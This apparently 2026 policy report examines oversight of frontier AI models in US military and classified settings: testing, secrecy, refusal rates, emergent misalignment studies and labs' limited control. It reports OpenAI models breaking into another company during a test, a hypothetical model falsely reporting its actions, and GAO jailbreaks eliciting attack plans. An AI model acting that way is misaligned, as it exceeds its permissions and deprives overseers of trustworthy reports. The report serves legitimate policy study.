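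A briefing is a weaker check than a test because officials hear only what the company decides to tell them. But these briefings gave the government early notice of an unusual hacking ability while Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense. In May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reported that officials were defending the company's designation as a supply-chain risk while trying to work out how to adopt its Mythos model.

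### How the arrangements changed in 2026

Trump's June order, as printed in the Federal Register, lets a developer ask whether a model still under development crosses the NSA's threshold for hacking ability. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may not learn exactly what worried them. The government also helps choose which trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive a covered model early.

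According to the Congressional Research Service, the program could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Defense One reports that the White House also told developers it would leave open-weight models out of the program. That omission is strange from a safety standpoint, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

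The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the administration showed that it could take a model off the market by other means. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both. The administration feared that the models could reach Chinese or Russian intelligence services and help with cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

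*White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model. These companies may have welcomed the help, but after seeing what happened to Anthropic, a lab would have good reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. That pressure came from export controls, which the government can use whether or not a lab has a defense contract.

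### Does any of this require military sales?

The benefits of testing are a good reason to work with the government but a poor reason to sell it military AI, because the testing agreements don't depend on such sales. CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came almost a year before the Department of Defense announced its large awards to the two companies. The NNSA's work is harder to separate from national security, since the agency looks after nuclear weapons, but it was testing Claude for dangerous knowledge, not buying it for the armed forces. Classified testing may require a facility clearance, but a civilian agency can sponsor one.

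A lab may also lose access to testers over an unrelated dispute. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. The NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and issued stop-work orders to the company.

The district court's account doesn't list the nuclear safety tests among the work that stopped. The classifier ran on Anthropic's own traffic, so a stop-work order wouldn't have switched it off. But the order could have cut the company off from the only people who could tell it whether the warning signs were still correct. The court blocked the president's directive on March 26, and in August it ruled that the Department of Energy, among others, had unlawfully ended its use of Anthropic's products.

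The dispute had nothing to do with nuclear safety, but the NNSA answers to the same president as the Department of Defense. The waivers in Trump's June memorandum could now protect some testing from a similar dispute, if officials grant them.

### Are the testers independent of the users?

CAISI brings in experts from agencies that also want to use AI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Departments of Defense and Energy and the NSA among the members of a group that tests models for national security risks. These agencies have knowledge that CAISI would struggle to find elsewhere. The June memorandum also requires them to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, which gives them a reason to hope that a model passes.

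Models for military use go through another round of testing, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. Before the Department of Defense approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of people and with baselines from other models. These tests can show whether the model is secure and works well enough for the department's purposes, but not whether those purposes are acceptable.

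The memorandum has a similar emphasis, requiring testing for qualities such as confidentiality, reliability and interoperability, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A model could do well on all of these and still be very effective for mass surveillance. CAISI is assigned to test commercial systems, so it may never examine a government variant such as Claude Gov.

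The NSA has the greatest conflict of interest because it both evaluates models' hacking abilities and uses them. There is no public evidence that it has skewed a test to get a model sooner. VandeHei reported a secret NSA effort to slow AI down, which the agency denied. If true, the report suggests that the NSA doesn't always favor faster progress, though an agency can want a capability for itself while wanting to keep it from everyone else.

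Government testing is also subject to political pressure. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd raised the matter in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Brennan Center argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that cuts to agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests had already undermined trust in its oversight. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether testers found no problems or found one that their superiors preferred not to disclose.

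The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has more distance from the agencies that use AI. Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that in November 2026 the office's investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks. The office published these failures while the White House was still keeping its testing framework secret.

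*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should be free of commercial and political influence, disclose their financial ties, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. It also points out that developers can substantially influence when outsiders test, what they examine and what they publish. Government testers have an advantage over many private auditors because they don't depend on fees from the labs, but they are much weaker on political independence.

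Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under the NSA's program. These centers have the secure facilities and expertise for the work, and they don't rely on money from AI developers. But they already work under contract to the Department of Defense, so they would be more independent of the labs than of the military.

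## What does classification hide, and from whom?

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, although nobody had told them to. Anthropic's three incidents came to light soon afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). By early August, Meta had become the third lab to disclose an incident (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Five Democratic senators cited OpenAI's incident in a letter to the administration on August 3 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*).

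Within weeks, rival labs, outside researchers and Congress could ask whether other models had the same fault. If a model did something similar on a classified network, far fewer people would hear about it.

### Who stops hearing about faults

| Who | How they usually learn of a fault | What changes on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Using the model, news reports, company disclosures | They can't use that version, and agencies can refuse to release records about it |
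| Outside researchers | Testing the product and publishing the results | They can test only the commercial version |
| Other labs | Reading each other's disclosures and outside research | They depend on an agency or a cleared colleague to pass on a warning |
| Legislators | Press reports, hearings, letters to companies | A few committees can get secret reports, but members can't discuss them openly |
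| The lab's own staff | Usage logs, filters, customer complaints | Cleared staff hear what the agency tells them and can't repeat it to uncleared colleagues |

Classification hides only some faults from outsiders. A government model usually shares most of its training with a commercial one, so a problem that outsiders find in the commercial model may also exist in the government one. They are more likely to miss faults that come from the government model's extra training, its missing filters, or the tools and data it can reach on the classified network.

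The people who still have access may not recognize a safety problem when they see one. An intelligence analyst might notice that a model worked around a restriction and treat it as a glitch. A safety researcher would want to know whether it had happened before, but may never hear of it. An agency can get around this by describing the problem without the secret details, as the NNSA did with its list of warning signs for nuclear conversations, but somebody has to decide that the effort is worthwhile.

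### The contracts

A contract can show who has agreed to look for a model's faults, though not the faults themselves. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its classified deal with the Department of Defense. To see more, the outlet had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the suit.

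The government's many redactions include an entire section of OpenAI's February 27 agreement called "System Oversight." According to Biddle, the government also redacted descriptions of products added to the contracts after the original deals, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but their classified contracts, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September, may have one.

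Even the pages the government released are hard to rely on. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Department of Defense confirmed that the document containing the request for models with "minimal refusal rates" was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that said the document was not the final version.

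OpenAI said it had rejected the wording, and a Defense Department spokesman said no active contract contained it. They may well be right, but neither had produced the correct document when Biddle reported the dispute. The government had also redacted all the text under the matching heading in the contract for classified networks.

Agencies have kept other AI records from the public. The Air Force released records of a generative AI test with whole pages redacted, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*. Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts had disappeared, and that a defense official cited national security exceptions in the procurement rules. The War Horse, a nonprofit news organization, is suing to find out how senior military officials use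 generative AI (Democracy Defenders Fund, *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records*, 2026).

### The secret testing framework

Trump's June executive order required secrecy only for the hacking benchmark, but the administration also chose not to publish the rest of the testing program. On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the work as "secret safety measures" and reported that technology companies were also pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing.

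Axios expected the framework to cover confidentiality and nondisclosure. If it does, it may determine whether anyone outside the process learns about faults that government testers find. Outsiders also can't tell what happens when a model does badly in the tests, or whether the lab has to fix the problems before release.

The administration's handling of Anthropic in June had already shown the problem. According to the senators' letter, officials did not disclose the security concern behind the export suspension at the time and later described it as a narrow jailbreak finding. The administration and Anthropic then negotiated in private for 18 days. Nobody outside the talks could judge how serious the fault was or check whether other labs' models shared it.

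The senators asked for an unclassified reply, with a secret annex if necessary. One of their nine questions was about officials' requests, including informal ones, for a lab to change its model, and how the government records those requests. Without such a record, even an inspector with full clearance might be unable to tell later why a model had changed.

One of the five, Mark Warner, has more access to secrets than most legislators because he is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he still joined the complaint that the standards were opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In October, two Democratic senators asked about industry influence on the framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

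Objections came from conservatives as well as Democrats. In September, 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that some portions might need to stay secret, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source labs.

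Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). A Semafor column argued that the government wasn't hiding much because it hadn't yet worked out how to evaluate these models. But when the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records, the government's list of withheld records showed that it did have a seven-page framework, dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government withheld all 60 pages it had found, despite a September agreement with the group (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

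Classification also hides information from allies. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few outside bodies that had been finding faults before release, could lose access to the models.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed a White House plan at the end of September that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. It matters a great deal whether those audits will cover classified deployments, since auditors without clearances could examine only the commercial ones.

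### Do published safety reports cover government models?

Labs publish a system card with most major releases, describing how they tested the model and what they found. These documents mainly cover commercial models. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but the announcement included no results. A reader could study the system card for the closest commercial Claude model, but would have to guess how the government version differed.

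The labs' safety frameworks generally base testing on what a model can do, regardless of the customer, so on paper they should cover government variants. But they don't require a lab to publish separate results for each variant. Risk reports, which discuss a company's models and safeguards more broadly, can also omit important details. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic blacked out caveats about its security controls that were unrelated to any classified contract.

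California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A government variant might qualify, depending on how much the lab has changed. But the law lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. So readers should normally be able to tell that something is missing, unless the redaction itself has to be kept secret.

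The European Union relies more on regulators than on the public to scrutinize AI safety reports. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that do must send detailed safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only when needed to deal with serious risks, and can remove details that would weaken safeguards or expose commercial secrets. The AI Office therefore gets a fuller view of the commercial model than the public does. It is unlikely to get the same view of a version that only American agencies use, since the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defense or national security.

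### Blowing the whistle on a classified model

Suppose a cleared engineer at a lab discovers that a model on a secret network is giving analysts false accounts of its own actions, and managers ignore the engineer's warning. The engineer has some legal protection, but only if they report the problem to the right people.

Federal law forbids defense contractors from punishing employees who report certain wrongdoing, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, related to a Department of Defense contract. Employees can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, an official responsible for the contract, or a manager whose job is to investigate such problems. Classified evidence must still go through a secure channel to someone cleared to receive it.

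Work for intelligence agencies, including the NSA, falls under separate rules. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets contractors' employees take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. A 2018 law added protection for these employees against retaliation.

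An urgent concern can be a serious deficiency in how an intelligence activity operates, which could plausibly include a model that deceives its users. The definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so an engineer who believes a lawful surveillance program is wrong would have a much weaker claim than one who finds a malfunction.

None of this protects someone who takes classified evidence to a journalist, an outside researcher or an uncleared colleague on the safety team. That can be a crime under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense. Even a whistleblower who follows the rules may fear losing their clearance and therefore their job.

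California's law protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks when they report those risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and a state law can't authorize anyone to disclose federal secrets. Employees who rely on the law are safest reporting faults they can demonstrate on the commercial model.

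### What secrecy protects

Some findings about AI are dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak is useful to attackers until the lab fixes it, and a detailed report on a model's hacking ability may show them what to try. Disclosing a fault found on a military network might reveal what the armed forces use the model for. Tests also lose value if developers can study the questions and train their models to pass them.

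These are good reasons to hide particular results, but not the rules. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the program works. That seems right, because an attacker would learn very little from knowing who tests a model, who receives the results, and who can demand a fix.

Brundage and colleagues also think that publishing everything would be a mistake, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors study the confidential material under strict controls and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. The full reports would go to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. The group also wants governments to make audits a condition of their purchases, with especially strong requirements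 in areas such as defense.

Inspectors general can already investigate classified programs, and the armed services and intelligence committees can demand secret briefings on them. The 2025 prototype contracts also require the labs to warn the department about risks from their upcoming models. An official may therefore know about a danger that no outsider has heard of.

Recent changes have weakened some of these checks. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Department of Defense's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. Heidy Khlaaf pointed out in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that the department had halved its operational testing office. As of November 2026, officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

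The labs' warnings also have a weakness, because the labs are describing the risks of products they want to sell. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* describes industry leaders taking a growing role in testing and overseeing technology they have a financial stake in. Outsiders can check some of what a company says about its commercial models, but on a classified network the only one able to check may be the customer, which wants the system to work.

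### A nuclear missile left on alert

The history of nuclear weapons shows what can happen when a warning reaches only people with clearances. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear accidents, describes problems with the Short-Range Attack Missile, which American bombers carried while standing ready for takeoff. Weapons engineers worried that a fire could set off the conventional explosives in its warhead and scatter plutonium.

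In September 1980, a B-52 carrying these missiles caught fire at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, but the wind kept the flames away from the weapons. In 1988, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory described the danger to senators in a closed hearing, but the missiles stayed on the planes. In May 1990, The Washington Post reported on the laboratories' safety concerns, and in June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off the alert bombers.

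Secrecy wasn't the only cause of the delay. The Air Force wanted the missile ready for use, and removing it became easier as the Cold War ended. But secrecy spared the Air Force from defending its choice in public. The official channels had worked as intended and the experts had warned Congress, yet the fault remained.

For the correction, the public only needed to know that a fire might spread plutonium, not how the warhead was designed. The House Armed Services Committee then asked three physicists with access to secret information to review the arsenal's safety, and they published an unclassified report in December 1990. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues propose for AI.

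Engineers at the weapons laboratories were cleared to study the weapon that worried them, an advantage that many AI safety teams lack. An AI lab could probably fix a faulty model much faster than the Air Force could replace a missile, but only if someone told the lab about the fault.

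## Do government versions of models refuse less, and are they less safe?

Anthropic says that Claude Gov, the government version with the fullest public record, refuses less than the commercial Claude. It is harder to tell whether Claude Gov is less safe, because a lower refusal rate can mean that the lab has stopped blocking legitimate work or that the model has become more willing to follow harmful orders.

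A lab can adapt a model for government use by changing its training, the filters and monitoring around it, or the usage policy. An analyst whose request fails may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it, but the difference matters when restoring a safeguard later. The operator can switch a filter back on, but changes made in training are part of the model itself. Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model and replace the old one.

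### What is different about Claude Gov

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, mentions Claude Gov, a version of Claude fine-tuned for classified networks. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. According to the complaint, Claude Gov is "less prone to refuse" requests that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians, such as those involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

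Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), describes a narrower change. It mentions fewer refusals only for classified information, alongside improvements in languages and in interpreting cybersecurity data. The complaint may be more complete, but by then Anthropic also had a reason to stress how far it had accommodated the military.

It isn't clear which values Anthropic trains into the government models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, applies to "mainline, general-access Claude models". Some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it, and Anthropic says it will keep evaluating how to make those models meet the document's core objectives. The passage doesn't name Claude Gov, but a model available only on classified networks isn't general-access, so the constitution may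 not all apply to it.

Some officials object to the constitution itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael of the Department of Defense called it an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws".

The change in filters is clearer than the change in training. Commercial Claude runs with safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't block the prompt or alter the model's answer. Anthropic can't see the scores, so they are useful only if someone in the government reads them.

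Anthropic also loosened the usage policy. As of January 2026, the version for the department's partner platforms permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The ordinary policy forbids civilians from exploiting cyber vulnerabilities or watching people without their consent. Both policies still limited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

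The monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't enforce the policy by technical means, so of these layers, only the model's training can stop a forbidden request as it happens. It therefore matters how much Anthropic reduced refusals and on which subjects.

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it isn't supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training for classified work, and that it keeps full control of its safety stack. It adds that other labs have reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That fairly describes Claude Gov's filters, though Claude Gov still has some of Anthropic's safety training. Unlike OpenAI's agreement, Google's classified agreement requires the company to adjust its filters when the government asks.

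### Why agencies want fewer refusals

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude sometimes refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which has an obvious need to ask about dangerous germs. In an email exchange with Michael that began that December, Amodei described the problem as "almost resolved".

*A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026), a news report reposted on a blog, gives a possible cause. It says a safeguard against bioweapons effectively banned the word "pathogen", and CDC staff needed weeks to get permission to work around it. This is weak evidence, because the report dates the incident to 2026 and the court dates it to 2025. But if the account is right, the problem was a crude filter, which Anthropic could have fixed without making the model more compliant.

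The government's lawyers brought up the incident repeatedly in the lawsuit. The district court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had been malicious or even negligent, or that the CDC was unhappy with the solution. Still, the incident shows why a public health agency would want a different version of the model from the one Anthropic sells to everybody.

The armed forces also worry about restrictions when time is short. Michael said in February 2026 that the military might get used to a company's model and then be "prevented from using it" in an urgent situation, according to CBS News. Officials gave the example of a nuclear-capable missile heading for the United States. They were talking about company restrictions in general, and the dispute with Anthropic was mostly about contract terms, but a refusal caused by the model's training would be just as unwelcome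 in such a situation.

This helps explain the request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", a phrase in an updated version of the company's 2025 prototype contract. Biddle reported that a separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026 indicates that the company accepted a version of that update. OpenAI says that the wording came from an earlier draft by the department, that it rejected the wording, and that the department agreed to remove it.

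The government's lawyer gave conflicting answers about which version was final, so the paperwork is poor evidence of what OpenAI supplied, though it is good evidence of what the department wanted.

By September 2026, the department was using what Vincent called "military-tuned" frontier models, and staff had access to "government-tuned" ones on GenAI.mil. Vincent doesn't explain what the tuning changed. It may have reduced refusals, taught the models military vocabulary, or done something else. One official was less productive on government systems than at home with a paid Claude subscription, but blamed missing tools, such as the ability to build agents, rather than refusals.

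### How often do models refuse military questions?

The most direct measurement comes from FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable. For the study, US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers would commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse.

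The team gave the questions to 31 public models and three military ones. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't", and when it found one, a second AI model classified the answer as a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. The team counted blank answers separately because they probably came from filters around the model.

| Model | Refused | Evaded or blank | Answered |
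|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 3.0% | 42.4% |
| Grok 4 | 45.1% | 12.8% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1% | 14.9% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.5% | 19.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 7.6% | 66.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 96.7% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 33.8% | 2.1% | 63.7% |

The veterans were looking for questions that would cause trouble, so these rates don't show how often a model would refuse in ordinary work. The rates also varied widely with small changes. One version of Grok 4.1 refused 41.6% of the questions when it answered immediately and 83.3% when it reasoned first. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45.1% of the veterans' questions but only 29.3% of 1,500 similar questions that other AI models had generated from them.

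Military tuning can add to a model's knowledge of the armed forces without reducing its refusals. EdgeRunner built its 20B model from one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which had refused 97.0% of the military questions. The refusal rate was almost the same after EdgeRunner's military training.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) got a very different result. None of the 21 models they tested refused more than 1.7% of 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question asks what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military advantage, and only with feasible precautions.

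The researchers had reviewed the questions to avoid violent content that might trigger a filter, and a model has less reason to refuse a multiple-choice question about a rule than a request to explain how to do something. A refusal rate can therefore be below 2% or above 95% depending on what the tester asks. A contract that required "minimal refusal rates" would mean very little unless both sides had agreed on the questions.

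Wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals in this test. Average accuracy ranged from 95.4% for the best models to 81.1% for the worst. If an officer asks about proportionality and the model confidently picks the wrong rule, the result could be worse than a refusal, because an officer who is refused would at least turn to a lawyer or a manual.

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and neither included Claude Gov or a version that OpenAI, Google or xAI had adapted for the government. The results help explain why agencies ask for such versions, but they can't show how much less those versions refuse.

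### Does a model that refuses less give up safety?

Suppose an army doctor asks how a nerve agent affects the body, and the commercial model refuses. A lab could change which subjects it permits by training a government variant to answer medical questions like this one while still refusing to help anyone poison a town's water supply. If the lab instead weakened refusals on all subjects, the variant would help the doctor but might also help the poisoner.

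Both variants would do better than the commercial model on the veterans' questions, because those questions are all meant to be legitimate. To tell the two variants apart, a tester would also have to give them harmful orders and see which ones each variant followed. An agency that measures only how rarely a variant refuses the agency's own staff would not learn whether it also follows harmful orders.

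FitzGerald and colleagues want developers to remove only the safety behaviors that keep soldiers from doing their jobs, and to preserve many of the others. But in their own experiment, they weakened EdgeRunner 20B's refusals in general, which raised the share of the veterans' questions it answered from 3.0% to 69.5%. Its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

The version with the 2% loss also did 13% worse on a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Versions that answered about 93% of the questions lost 12% to 22% on military tasks. The researchers concluded that a military model should be trained for that purpose from an early stage. The tests they reported cover knowledge and skill, so they don't show whether the altered model would also have followed an illegal order.

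How much refusals improve safety depends on who is using the model. On the public internet, users are anonymous and some are criminals. On a classified network, users have passed background checks and their employer knows who they are, so there are fewer outsiders for refusals to stop. Refusals could still stop a rogue employee, or an agency that wants to use the model against its own country's citizens. Many critics of defense work worry about misuse by the agency itself, which vetting its staff does not prevent.

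Officials can reply that a model is in a poor position to judge an order. It sees one conversation and usually can't verify who the user is, what a commander has authorized, or whether lawyers have approved an operation. Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals, even though the questions were about following the rules. They warn that the rare refusals tended to involve serious matters such as how to treat detainees, where a soldier who gets no answer might do the wrong thing.

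This is a good argument for allowing whole categories of military work, but a weaker one for removing the model's refusals of orders that would be wrong in almost any context. A model can recognize a request to plan the killing of prisoners without information about the chain of command. The CDC's problem called only for allowing a category of work, since its staff needed help with a normally restricted subject, not a model that would comply with every request.

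### Can a small change in training spread?

A lab that tries to change only one of a model's behaviors may accidentally change others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Fine-tuning can make a model much less aligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model did worse on a test of honesty.

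Such experiments are an imperfect guide to government variants because they train models on bad behavior, which is quite different from teaching a model to summarize secret reports accurately. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, ran an experiment closer to what an agency might request. They trained two small open-weight models to stop refusing requests on one subject, without giving them harmful answers to copy, then checked whether the models still refused on other subjects.

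For one of the two, made by the French company Mistral, the refusal rates changed as follows.

| Subject of the request | Original model | After training on cybersecurity | After training on public safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Public safety | 94% | 64% | 36.6% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Toxic language | 100% | 99% | 96.5% |

Training the first model to refuse less on cybersecurity also reduced its refusals on other subjects, mainly public safety. Training it to refuse less on public safety, a broader subject, had much wider effects and more than halved its refusals of biased requests. The second model, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen series, showed a similar pattern, though its cybersecurity training had less effect on public safety. This suggests that reducing refusals on one well-defined subject is less risky than trying to reduce them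 everywhere, although results from two small models may not hold for a frontier model.

The researchers repaired much of the damage by mixing in examples of proper refusals on other subjects. In the Mistral model with public safety training, refusals on cybersecurity returned to 69.5%, slightly above their original rate, but refusals on bias recovered only to 56.5%. A lab that tested only the subject it meant to change would have missed the drop in refusals on other subjects.

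Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weaker refusal as a separate fault from misbehavior that nobody asked for. The difference matters for a government variant because a model that refuses less still needs a person to give it a bad order, while a misaligned one might deceive an analyst who made a proper request.

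Several studies have found limits to how far misalignment spreads. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across questions. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spreads easily between subjects when the task, such as giving advice, stays the same, but drops sharply when the task changes. If this holds for government models, a fault introduced by training a model to answer intelligence questions would be more likely to appear when it answers questions on other subjects than when it does a different kind of task.

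Researchers have also prevented the effect in an experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity linked to the misbehavior and blocked it throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size left the rate at 27.5%, so interfering with the model doesn't by itself explain the result. But researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, and a lab can't safely assume that a remedy from one experiment will work on its own models.

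There appear to be no published tests of this effect on Claude Gov or any other lab's government variant. Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Gov might have caught such a problem, but its announcement of the models gave no results. No public evidence shows that the variants are misaligned, but there is too little evidence to rule it out.

The test itself wouldn't require secret information. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares each fine-tuned model with the original on eight kinds of misbehavior, and uses a harmless round of fine-tuning as a control. It reports refusals and general ability separately, so that a model that has only become less capable doesn't look misaligned. A lab could run the same comparison on a government variant, on its own computers, before delivering it. That would be the best time, because once the model is on a classified network, correcting its training means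 building a replacement and putting it through the department's approval tests too.

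## Who at a lab can see or stop a classified use?

To limit how an agency uses its model on a classified network, a lab may be able to see the requests, block bad ones, change the model, or end the contract. These powers depend on each other. A lab won't know that the agency has broken the terms if it can't see the requests, and it can only object if it sees them but can't block them.

The four labs that won defense awards in July 2025 ended up with very different powers to see or stop classified uses, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. A court has examined Anthropic's arrangement. OpenAI has described its own and published some of the wording. Google's terms are known from press reports, and xAI has disclosed almost nothing.

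| Lab | See requests | Block them | Change the model | End the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Only through refusals trained in beforehand | Only by supplying a new model, which the government tests first | Terms not public; can't shut down a model already delivered |
| OpenAI | Says it can check use independently; what staff can read is not public | Says it controls the filters | Says it can update its classifiers | Says it could terminate if the government broke the terms |
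| Google | Not public | No veto over lawful operations | Must help adjust filters when the government asks | Not public |
| xAI | Not public | Not public; accepted "all lawful use" | Not public | Not public |

### Anthropic's limits were only contractual

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the main facts about Claude as undisputed. After Anthropic hands a model to the Department of Defense or one of its main contractors, it has no further role in the deployment. It can't read the department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records. Once the model is running, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare were terms in a usage policy, and no technical controls enforced them.

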